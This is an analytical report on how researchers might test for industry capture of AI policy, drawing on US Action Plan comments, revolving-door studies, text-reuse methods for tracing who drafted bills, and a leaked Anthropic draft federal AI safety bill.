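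For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used an AI model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify every response. Sixteen came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what the paper calls civil society. The researchers discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and assigned the rest to six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" for people who want fast development and few rules. They also read 45 submissions closely.

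Technology companies generally wanted American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about much else. Meta opposed export controls on the weights of open models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), while Anthropic asked for restrictions on exporting certain weights. Industry and civil society disagreed most clearly about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted it to, but civil society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states.

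The paper came out in June, a month before the plan, so it shows what groups wanted but not what they got. Its categories would also distort a study of whose requests were adopted. "Civil society" includes trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, which puts the US Chamber of Commerce and JPMorgan Chase in the same group as artists and civil rights organisations. If the government granted the Chamber's request to override state laws, a researcher using these categories would record a win for civil society. Worldviews are too broad to code as adopted or rejected, because two accelerationists can ask for quite different things.

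The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, made the comparison after the plan came out, focusing on about 755 responses from organisations and academics. The plan met common requests for education and training in AI, investment in energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business. It left out common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. Other parts came mainly from the administration, such as the campaign against "woke AI", an issue only a few organisations had raised. The plan also emphasised export controls, semiconductor manufacturing and military AI more than the commenters had.

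The IAPP compared themes and did not calculate adoption rates. The plan also met several requests that hardly anyone opposed. Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI taught across the curriculum, and Amazon and Google wanted workers retrained, so granting both doesn't show whom the government favoured. Disputed requests are more informative but harder to code.

| Request | Who disagreed | What the plan did | How a coder might record it |
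|---|---|---|---|
| More AI education and training | Hardly anyone | Backed both | Leave out, because undisputed |
| Override state AI laws | Technology companies for, many civil society groups against | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Partly adopted |
| Guardrails on high-risk uses | Many organisations for, venture capital firms against new mandates | Included no guardrails | Rejected |
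| Stronger copyright protection against AI training | Most individuals for, some organisations against | Did not mention copyright | Unclear |

Copyright is the hardest of these to code. The plan doesn't mention it, but in the speech that launched the plan, the president argued against enforcing copyright so strictly that it held back innovation. A coder who read only the plan would record that the government ignored the request, while one who also read the speech would record a win for the other side. Copyright also shows why a study should count requests rather than letters. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in were worried about copyright, but their letters amount to only one or two requests.

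Anthropic's submission is similarly hard to classify. In it, Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which survived under a new name and kept its security tests but not all of its aims. One researcher could reasonably count that as adoption and another as rejection.

### What a full adoption study would still need

A full study of the Action Plan would need to break the organisations' responses into separate requests, record who supported and opposed each, and group trade associations with the industries they represent. At least two people should code the results without knowing who made each request, since someone who already suspects capture may read an ambiguous passage as a win for industry. The study should also report separately on the requests that mattered most, because weakening one important duty could benefit a developer more than 20 training programmes.

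It would also need a record of what the administration wanted before anyone commented. In the January order, the administration had already promised to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and many of industry's requests for light regulation fitted that promise. As in the invented example, controlling for what the administration already wanted would probably shrink industry's advantage. The researcher would then have to ask who had influenced the order, which the comments can't show because they came later. The White House also backed an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws, and the researcher would want to establish whether officials had planned this before companies asked for something similar in their submissions.

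The IAPP notes that the plan has no force of law, although the president signed three executive orders alongside it that bind federal agencies. A request could be included in the plan and then fail because nobody funded it. The study should therefore check whether each request was carried out through orders, budgets and agency decisions. It should also look for private meetings in which companies asked for things they had left out of their published comments.

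### Later American requests and the EU's AI Act

Later in 2025 the government asked for comments again, this time about which rules were holding AI back. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* reported conflicting requests on several subjects. The Chamber of Commerce and others wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, wanted the government to treat AI training as fair use of copyrighted work, while the News/Media Alliance wanted the government to promote licensing agreements instead. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked for mandatory independent audits of high-risk systems.

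An adoption study of this round would be biased toward deregulatory requests from the start, because the government had asked what it should remove. A request for mandatory audits didn't answer that question and had little chance of being adopted. In Axios's view, the administration had also already made clear that it preferred deregulation and a single federal standard. If it then adopted most of industry's requests, little of that would be due to the comments.

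Tran and colleagues collected 40 US federal proposals and requests for information on AI that had drawn some response from the government, such as a report or guidance. They could not test whether public comments had influenced policy, because many of the 40 had not led to any regulation to compare them with.

Some of the groundwork exists for the European Union. In a 2024 article cited by Tran and colleagues, Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith examined what companies and other non-state groups wanted from European AI regulation. An adoption test would also require comparing those preferences with the AI Act that the EU passed. That comparison should treat the European Commission's proposal, the Parliament's amendments and the member governments' position as separate decisions, since a company could lose in Parliament and win back everything it had lost in the final negotiations.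 The requests that Wei's interviewees described, on open-source models and the computing threshold, would be good ones to start with, provided the researcher also found out who had argued against them.

### Decisions that go against industry

An adoption study can also produce evidence against capture. If a government repeatedly imposes costly duties over the objections of a united industry, the industry is probably not in control. Likelihood ratios show how much one such decision should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of capture is 25% beforehand, and that a captured body would have a 10% chance of imposing a costly duty and an uncaptured one a 40% chance. Learning that the body imposed the duty lowers the probability of capture to about 8%. For a duty that costs the industry little, the chances might be 50% and 60%, and the probability of capture would fall only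 to about 22%.

The test also works only if the industry is reasonably united. The Action Plan's emphasis on export controls went further than most commenters had asked, but it pleased some AI developers and disappointed others, so it is weak evidence on whether developers as a group had captured the policy. The measures against "woke AI" are somewhat better evidence against capture, because few organisations had asked for them and they could create extra work for companies that sell AI to the government. Microsoft had asked for a properly funded National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the IAPP reported that the agency had lost staff and money even as the plan gave it more to do. None of this would have cost the companies very much, though. Binding guardrails would have cost them more, and on those the plan gave opponents what they wanted.

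Defeats can be misleading in other ways. A captured regulator may still need to satisfy the public now and then, as both Peltzman and Olney recognised. An industry may also object loudly to a weak rule, hoping to avoid a stronger one. A researcher can check whether a defeat was real by looking at what companies did after the rule took effect. It probably was if they spent heavily to comply or kept fighting the rule in court, and probably wasn't if they changed nothing and stopped complaining.

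## What revolving doors show

Comments and final rules don't show the careers of the officials who made the decisions. An official who wrote a lenient AI rule may have come from a developer or may have been hoping to join one. People who allege capture often cite such job moves because job histories, unlike private conversations, are usually public.

Moves between regulators and industry can be very common. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cites a watchdog's count of 789 notices in five years in which former SEC staff disclosed that they intended to represent a company before the agency. More than half came from former staff of the enforcement division, which brings cases against companies. Nobody had proved that any of the people who filed notices had traded a favour for a job.

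### Three mechanisms and their predictions

An official may go easy on a company in the hope of working there. An official who used to work for a company may still see problems as the company does. Or an official may enforce the rules more strictly than colleagues do, to demonstrate skill to future employers. Each of these would produce a different pattern of decisions.

| Mechanism | Behaviour in office | Companies affected | When the effect is strongest |
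|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a future employer | Lenient | The future employer, and others that might offer a job | Near departure, and when those companies are hiring |
| Keeping a past employer's outlook | Lenient | The past employer, and perhaps its whole industry | From arrival, whether or not the official ever leaves |
| Advertising skill | Tough | Any company whose case would impress an employer | Before departure, if the new job uses the same skills |

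After the move, an official who advertised skill should be useful to any employer in the field, while one who sold favours or contacts is most useful to companies with business before the old agency. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites two studies in which companies' share prices rose unusually when they appointed former regulators. Investors evidently valued the appointments, but they would have done so whether the companies were gaining expertise or influence.

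Tough regulation doesn't always serve the public. In *The revolving door*, Zheng suggests that officials may try to increase demand for the services they will later sell by bringing more cases, widening their agency's powers or writing complicated rules. Zheng presents this as a possibility for others to test. For example, an official who planned to become an AI compliance consultant would gain from a rule that every developer needed a consultant to follow.

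### Patent examiners and their future employers

The clearest evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared examiners' decisions with the jobs they later took, and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

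Tabakovic and Wollmann also found evidence against an innocent explanation, that examiners may want to work for firms whose technology they admire and that such firms may file better applications. The affected patents gave their owners broader rights but were of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them. Better applications should not have led to worse patents. Examiners were also lenient toward other prospective employers. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were actively hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, and it is hard to see why the quality of a firm's inventions would follow its demand for examiners.

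This is strong evidence that the hope of a job changed examiners' decisions. It is weaker evidence of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because examiners may have guessed what prospective employers wanted without being asked. To meet the three-part test, an investigator would also need to show that firms knew about the leniency and encouraged it, for instance by preferring to hire examiners who had treated them well.

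Most studies identify officials interested in industry jobs only after they have left government. *Closing the Revolving Door* identifies them earlier, using payroll data on 23 million American federal employees. Some restrictions on what officials may do after leaving government apply only to those whose base salary exceeds a threshold. An unusual number of officials earn just less than that threshold, which suggests that they want to avoid the restrictions. The pattern is strongest in agencies with broad regulatory powers, little supervision by elected officials and frequent contact with high-paying industries. In those agencies, 32% of regulators gave up about 5% of their potential pay to stay below the threshold.

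These regulators also issued fewer rules, as capture theory predicts. But a count of rules doesn't show whether the rules they didn't issue would have helped the public.

### Officials who came from industry

In 1979 William Gormley studied votes at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, and found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to support the industry. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó later objected that the effect of a commissioner's old job is hard to separate from the effect of party (reported in deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*). A president who favours business may appoint commissioners from business. They might then vote for broadcasters because of the political views that got them appointed, rather than because they had worked in the industry.

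A second study of the FCC, by Jeffrey Cohen in 1986, covered commissioners' careers before and after their time in office. Later writers disagree about what it showed. deHaan and colleagues list it with Gormley's as evidence that industry experience made commissioners more sympathetic, while *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that Cohen found industry background unimportant in explaining votes. The FCC evidence that a past employer's outlook persists is therefore disputed.

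*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) used data from inspectors of Australian nursing homes to measure attitudes as well as conduct. It found that what people call capture was three separate things: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Identification and sympathy were unrelated to having come from the industry, but were more common among inspectors who hoped to work in it.

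The inspectors' attitudes and careers explained little of how toughly they enforced the standards. An inspector may sympathise with the manager of a struggling home and still report that it has too few nurses. A researcher who only surveyed the inspectors' opinions would have found plenty of apparent capture and missed how little it affected enforcement.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave. An agency could therefore become softer without any inspector changing their behaviour. The finding doesn't show why the tougher inspectors left. Nursing homes may have wanted to hire them, or the inspectors may have grown tired of arguing with managers.

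*Revolving Doors* (Jabotinsky, 2021) argues that moves from industry into government are the neglected risk, because the public tends to see them as generous while the newcomers may be captured without noticing. Jabotinsky bases this argument on how people absorb the habits of a workplace, and says that others still need to test it. In one small existing test, deHaan and colleagues looked at 195 records of lawyers working on SEC cases and found no systematic difference between those who had come from private law firms and the rest.

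### Securities lawyers who left for law firms

The same study provides the best-known evidence that officials enforce the law harder to advertise their skill. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 of them were still at the SEC, 103 had left for private law firms, and 37 had gone elsewhere.

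The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive personally, which risked making the lawyers unpopular with business. A win rate would have been a poor measure, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement.

SEC lawyers who later joined any private firm won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but didn't differ from the others on the remaining measures. The pattern became clearer when the researchers considered which firm each lawyer had joined. Those who left for firms that more often defended companies against the SEC had been tougher on companies. The researchers scored each firm by the number of times it had defended a client in the sample, so a lawyer who left for Latham & Watkins, which had defended six, scored six. Each extra point was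 associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% greater likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

Talent could explain this finding, because the best lawyers would get both better results and better job offers without trying harder to impress anyone. But the finding held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and attendance at an elite law school, and separately for how likely each lawyer was to leave. They add that talent alone should also have made lawyers who left for other firms look tougher, so the effect would not have depended so much on where the lawyer went.

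A more serious problem is that the study begins after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer could do a company a much bigger favour by persuading the SEC not to charge it, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but didn't charge. The researchers tried to get round this by looking at cases that would have been hard to drop because of heavy media coverage. They found no sign of leniency in those cases, but this is indirect evidence at best.

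The study also found some signs of favours. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms enforced less strictly on some measures if they worked in Washington, near the agency's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. Connections may be more useful in those cases. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, examines how the study measured career incentives and the quality of oversight. The career measure wrongly treats a lawyer who went easy on companies in the hope of a job, but never got one, as having no such incentive.

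### Why the findings differ

A patent applicant wants a patent, so an examiner can please a future employer by being lenient. A law firm that defends companies gets more business when the SEC is aggressive, and it wants to hire lawyers who understand how the SEC builds a case. DeHaan and colleagues might have found something closer to the patent result if they had studied SEC lawyers who joined the companies they had investigated.

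The studies also measured different things. Gormley counted votes, which party loyalty can explain, while the Australian study compared opinions with enforcement. The patent study could compare grants with refusals, but the SEC study lacked data on cases the agency had dropped. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judge the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports their concern that the SEC's division heads may bring cultural biases with them, and notes that conclusions about the revolving door vary by agency.

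Two mechanisms can affect the same person at different times. deHaan and colleagues cite a study of credit rating analysts who moved to companies they had rated. The analysts tended to be tough raters, except in the year before they left. An average over their whole careers would have hidden the change.

### Moves between AI companies and government

Birhane and colleagues found ten reported revolving-door cases in the 100 news articles they analyzed: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, two American and two British, the official still owned part of a company while in office. These counts, like the paper's others, come from press reports, so they don't show how often such moves occur or whether they affected regulation.

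Their paper also mentions Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI developer. O left office in 2022, the year before Mistral was founded, so he could not have favoured it as a minister. Any suspicion has to be about his later arguments against strict EU duties on the kind of model Mistral builds. His contacts in government might have helped, but the French government also wanted a national AI champion and may have needed no persuading.

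Several American moves are easy to document:

- Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.
- Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic.
- Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in President Trump's first term, then worked for Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, and returned in 2025 to run the White House science office.

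In Britain, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the AI Safety Institute, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time published its advice, which included a bar on lobbying the government for the companies until two years after he left office. Such advice records the job and its conditions, but it can't show whether the prospect of a job affected anything Sunak did as prime minister.

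An ownership stake differs from a job because the official gains as soon as a decision raises the company's value. American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, got White House waivers for AI and cryptocurrency when he became Trump's adviser on them in 2025, and he continued to work at his investment firm. That November, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokesperson denied any conflict of interest and said he had followed the rules.

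A waiver is good evidence that an official had a financial interest and that the government knew about it, but weak evidence that the interest changed a decision. Sacks favoured light regulation, as did the president who appointed him, so he might well have given the same advice without a financial interest.

### How a small labour market affects the evidence

Few people know how to test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and many of them work for the companies that build such models. Suppose 1,000 people outside government have the skills, and 800 of them work for developers. An institute that hired 50 of the 1,000 at random would get about 40, or 80%, from developers, so that share of industry hires would not be a sign of capture.

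Hiring from developers is also weaker evidence of capture if uncaptured AI bodies do it almost as often as captured ones. With invented numbers, if captured bodies hire from developers with probability 0.98 and uncaptured ones with probability 0.95, learning of such a hire raises the probability of capture from 25% to just under 26%.

The places people never go may be more informative. An article on ProMarket examined moves between the SEC's enforcement division and the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders, who do similar work. None of the enforcement lawyers the writer identified in 2015 had left to do traditional work of that kind, and none of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had done it before. An analyst could check an AI institute the same way, comparing moves to developers with moves to universities and to groups that criticise developers. The comparison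 would have to account for the number of jobs and the pay, since a small charity that hires one person a year won't take many officials, however many want to work there.

Closing the revolving door also has drawbacks. Law and Long (2011) found in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* that commissioners had less expertise and served shorter terms in American states that restricted their later employment. States with less expert commissioners may have been more likely to pass such laws, so the laws may not be the cause. Still, Jabotinsky argues that the prospect of a private job lets agencies hire top experts for relatively low pay. An AI institute that lost its experts would depend more on what developers told it.

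### Policy fellows paid by outside donors

The interested party doesn't have to be a company. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of the concern was about Horizon's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that prioritises catastrophic risk from AI. Critics said the fellows were drawing policymakers' attention toward speculative disasters and away from harms such as discrimination. Some added that the licensing rules favoured by people worried about catastrophe would help leading developers, including companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

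Horizon replied that its funders have no say in which fellows it selects, where they work or what they do there. That answers the charge that a donor instructs the fellows, but it doesn't fully address the worry about their outlook, because a programme can attract people who already share its funder's priorities.

In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had also helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone who counts Horizon's fellows as a sign of capture should count these too. In both cases the funding shows who wanted AI expertise in government, but to show capture an investigator would still have to find a decision that a fellow had changed.

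Researchers could look for such a decision by comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that applied and didn't get one. Suppose both groups devoted 20% of their AI work to catastrophic risk beforehand, and a year later the share is 45% in offices with a fellow and 40% in the others. The fellows could account for about five points of the 25-point rise in their offices, and events or public concern for the rest. Comparing offices with fellows to those that never applied would be misleading, because an office that already worries about catastrophe has more reason to ask for someone who understands it.

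### Comparing future employers with their rivals

Comparing how an official treated a future employer with how the same official treated its rivals is a better test than counting moves. Suppose an official at a body that licenses AI models receives 20 requests for exemptions from developer A and 20 from developer B, and later joins A. The official grants 14 of A's requests (70%) and ten of B's (50%), while colleagues who never leave grant 65% of A's and 50% of B's. A probably fared better with the official because it sent better requests, since the official's gap is 20 percentage points and the colleagues' is 15, which leaves a difference of only five points, or one request, that the future job could account for.

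The dates of the decisions could change that verdict. Suppose the official granted five of A's first ten requests and nine of the other ten in the final year, while granting half of B's throughout. Favouring a future employer would produce this pattern. An outlook acquired in an earlier job at A would have shown from the start, and an official who was advertising skill would probably have become tougher on both companies. But an official who treated A exactly as the colleagues did would still grant nine or more out of ten requests about 9% of the time by chance, so one such official would be reason to investigate but not enough to draw a conclusion.

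AI institutes mostly don't grant licences, so an analyst would have to look at other decisions, such as whose models they test first and which findings they publish. For example, the American institute agreed to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and announced both agreements on the same day in August 2024. Kelly, its director at the time, later joined Anthropic. The timing of the announcements didn't favour Anthropic, but a fuller comparison would need to look at how the institute tested the two companies' models.

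This test can't detect leniency toward a whole industry. Someone with stakes in hundreds of AI companies gains from policies that help all of them, and may not favor any one company. To detect this kind of leniency, researchers can compare officials with and without industry ties on questions where developers disagree with other groups. The officials should belong to the same party, or Dal Bó's objection to Gormley applies again.

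It also needs adapting when the suspected favour is a change in priorities. NewsLab describes a study that sorted the words of 7,530 FCC documents into 24 topics, then looked at commissioners' parties, their careers and how often they discussed each topic. Party affected which topics commissioners were likely to discuss. A similar study of an AI institute could measure whether bias, biological weapons or loss of control took up more of its documents after someone joined from a developer. It would have to compare any change with the earlier trend, because a government that has already decided to concentrate on biological weapons will look for people who know about them.

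## Tracing who wrote the text

Sorting an agency's documents by topic shows what officials discussed, and comparing the documents' exact wording with other people's writing can show where the text came from. The drafting provenance of a law, rule, code or standard is the record of who first wrote its words. This record can be stronger evidence than a job move, because two people seldom write the same long sentence independently.

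Lawmakers rarely disclose who wrote a bill's text. Harvard Political Review's *Ghostwriting the Government* notes that when American state legislators introduce a bill based on an outside group's model policy, the bill doesn't credit the group. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from plagiarism detection to trace the text.

### How text matching works

A program splits a bill and a lobbyist's draft into short, overlapping sequences of words and lists the sequences they share. The researcher then removes legal boilerplate (stock phrases that appear in many statutes), checks that the draft is older than the bill, and reads the remaining matches.

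An invented bill contains this clause: "Nothing in this Act shall be construed to authorize the Secretary to require any developer to test an AI model before using it internally." A lobbyist's draft contains the same clause, but with "a developer" instead of "any developer". The bill's clause is 24 words long, so it contains 20 five-word sequences, one starting at each of the first 20 words. All but the five that include "any" also appear in the lobbyist's draft, which gives a score of 15 out of 20, or 75%.

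However, the first 13 words, up to "require", also occur in older statutes, and they account for nine of the 15 matches. Removing those nine from both counts leaves six matches among 11 sequences, or 55%. This lower score is better evidence because the six remaining matches form an unbroken run of ten words, from "developer" to "internally", which is the part a lobbyist would care about.

The score says little about what a clause does, as two other versions of the invented bill show.

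| How the bill differs from the lobbyist's draft | Matches | Matches without boilerplate | Does the lobbyist get the protection it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "any developer" instead of "a developer" | 15 of 20 (75%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | Yes |
| "after using it" instead of "before using it" | 16 of 20 (80%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | No |
| Reworded as "The Secretary may not make companies test AI systems that only their own staff use" | None | None | Yes |

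The length of the sequences also matters, because short ones produce more coincidental matches and long ones miss lightly edited text. With ten-word sequences, the first version of the clause would have only 15, and the single change from "a" to "any" would break ten of them, so the score would be 33% instead of 75%.

Even when a long passage matches and the dates are in the right order, the match may have an innocent explanation. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the American states, drafts laws so that states can adopt them in the same words. Lobbyists also copy from statutes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that share core priorities, and finds that their core elements are inspiring a possible federal bill. Before tracing a federal AI bill to a developer's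 draft, a researcher would have to check both against the state texts.

### OpenAI's "without attribution" statement

People can mistake boilerplate for evidence as easily as a program can. The proposals that OpenAI (2025) sent to the White House for the AI Action Plan include a first-page statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". Read alone, this boilerplate looks like an offer to ghostwrite government policy.

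But the government had prescribed the statement. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) required every respondent to include it. OpenAI copied it word for word, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group (CDT, 2025). That April, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) required the same wording from people commenting on a federal research strategy. The statement has 34 words, so a program that failed to remove it would find 30 matching five-word sequences in OpenAI's and CDT's submissions.

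The statement shows that the government reserved the right to use anyone's text without saying whose it was. It is therefore not evidence that OpenAI expected special treatment. Because the White House published the responses, outsiders can look for text borrowed from them.

Searches for matching text could still miss some borrowing. OpenAI's submission proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", that would give companies a single "front door" to the government and test foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". Less than three months later, Lutnick announced that the institute would become industry's primary point of contact and would look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The ideas are very similar and the timing is consistent with borrowing, but the wording differs enough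 that a search for five-word matches would probably find nothing.

That resemblance is a good reason to ask for the department's files, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's proposal caused the change. Anthropic had also asked the government to test foreign models, and President Trump had called the Chinese model DeepSeek a wake-up call in January, before either company wrote. OpenAI had also wanted participating companies to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, but Lutnick did not offer that in his announcement.

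### Model bills in American states

The best-studied source of copied legislation is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with companies and drafts model bills for them to introduce. Using two new datasets of these bills, Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business’s “Model Bills”?*, found that lawmakers rely on business's proposals when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathise with business. LSE's *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity* (2014) summarises the state-level pattern, in which ALEC's bills did better where the legislature had less money and its members spent less time on legislation.

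Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin later did a larger study, *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*. They digitised nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group and compared them with all state legislation introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013. The comparison depended on the leak, because a program can't match a bill to a document that nobody outside the lobby has seen. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers wrote the text themselves.

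In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a much broader search, not limited to ALEC. More than 30 reporters worked on it over two years, using an analysis engine that ran on hundreds of cloud computers, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Boing Boing (2019) reports that the engine compared over a million state bills with model legislation and could recognise paraphrases and synonyms, which a plain five-word search can't do. The search found more than 10,000 copied bills, of which more than 2,100 became law.

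Roughly one bill in a hundred was a copy, and about a fifth of the copies passed. That rate means little without a comparison with other bills, which pass at a similar rate in many states. Boing Boing attributes all 10,000 copied bills to lobbyists, but Splinter's *State Politics Are Completely Broken* reports that industry groups pushed a little over 4,000 of them for their own benefit. Many of the others came from ideological groups.

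A copied bill may also be one result of a longer relationship between a legislator and the group that wrote it. Hertel-Fernandez told the Center for Public Integrity that ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and provides them with relationships as well as model bills. If so, a legislator who had absorbed ALEC's outlook could write an original bill that served ALEC's members equally well, and no text-matching program would flag it.

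### Copied amendments to the EU's data protection law

European legislators received similar help with the law that became the General Data Protection Regulation. Members of the European Parliament's lead committee proposed more than 3,000 amendments to it. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, and a group of German journalists and programmers launched LobbyPlag, a website that showed amendments beside the lobbying papers they resembled. Some amendments repeated passages from Amazon, eBay or the American Chamber of Commerce almost word for word. The site's founders traced about a quarter of one British member's amendments to lobbyists.

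Digital rights groups had also written some of the copied text. A match shows that a group's words reached the person who proposed the amendment, and if the group never published the paper, it also shows that the group had access. It doesn't show whether the amendment would harm the public. A patients' association might draft a clause requiring hospitals to report their mistakes, and a legislator who copied it word for word could be helping the public.

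LobbyPlag dealt with this by also rating whether amendments would strengthen or weaken privacy. Those ratings assume that more privacy protection is better, which a company could dispute, but the site still kept the question of who wrote an amendment separate from what it would do.

Wording that gets into an amendment may also never become law. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2016 allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is not what the companies had been lobbying for.

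### Copying without a change of mind

A legislator who copies a lobbyist's text has not necessarily been bought or persuaded. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed a different explanation. They wanted to explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying were meant to change votes.

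Hall and Deardorff argued that legislators care about more issues than they have time for. A lobbyist gives allies information, political intelligence and labour, including draft text, so they can do more of what they already wanted to do. Hall and Deardorff called this a legislative subsidy and compared it to a matching grant, in which a donor adds to whatever the recipient spends on a particular cause.

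In their model, a legislator divides limited time and staff between issues, and the subsidy reduces how much of both is needed to make progress on one of them. In an invented example, an office has 60 hours a month for AI and splits them equally between testing for dangerous abilities and preventing discrimination. Each proposal takes ten hours to prepare, so the office produces three on each subject. A developer then offers to do half the work on testing proposals. The office now produces six testing proposals in its 30 hours, and still produces three on discrimination. Two-thirds of its proposals now concern testing, up from half, although nobody in the office has changed their views or how they divide their time.

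The developer's help could also benefit the work on discrimination. If the office insisted on equal progress on both subjects, it would spend 20 hours on testing and 40 on discrimination, and produce four proposals on each. The help would then have led to an extra discrimination proposal, which the developer did not intend.

Hertel-Fernandez's results fit this theory well, since the lawmakers most likely to use ALEC's bills were short of resources and sympathetic to business. The theory weakens the common inference that a legislator who copies text has been corrupted. It doesn't rule out capture, because a subsidy can still change what a legislature does. In the first version of the example, the developer caused the whole increase in testing proposals. If that increase moved policy away from the public interest and the developer had sought it for its own benefit, the case could meet Carpenter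 and Moss's test even if the developer changed no one's mind.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) set out its main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

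Independent evaluators would register with the department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

Safety advocates found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the court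 would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so once the bill had overridden state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on models that escape containment. But overall, he thought it showed that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

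Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied publicly, and Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had been promoting a policy framework for months and federal policymakers wanted to see it as a bill. Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. He defended a demanding standard for blocking models as a guard against abuse, but said the power must not be so hard to use that nobody ever used it. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was unpersuaded, arguing that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

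According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that he had not read it.

Anthropic has confirmed who wrote this draft and that its author had access to Congress, so a matching program isn't needed to establish either. The draft is also unusually good evidence of what the company asked for because, unlike a lobbying filing, it states a position, including the exact conditions under which a court could stop one of Anthropic's own models.

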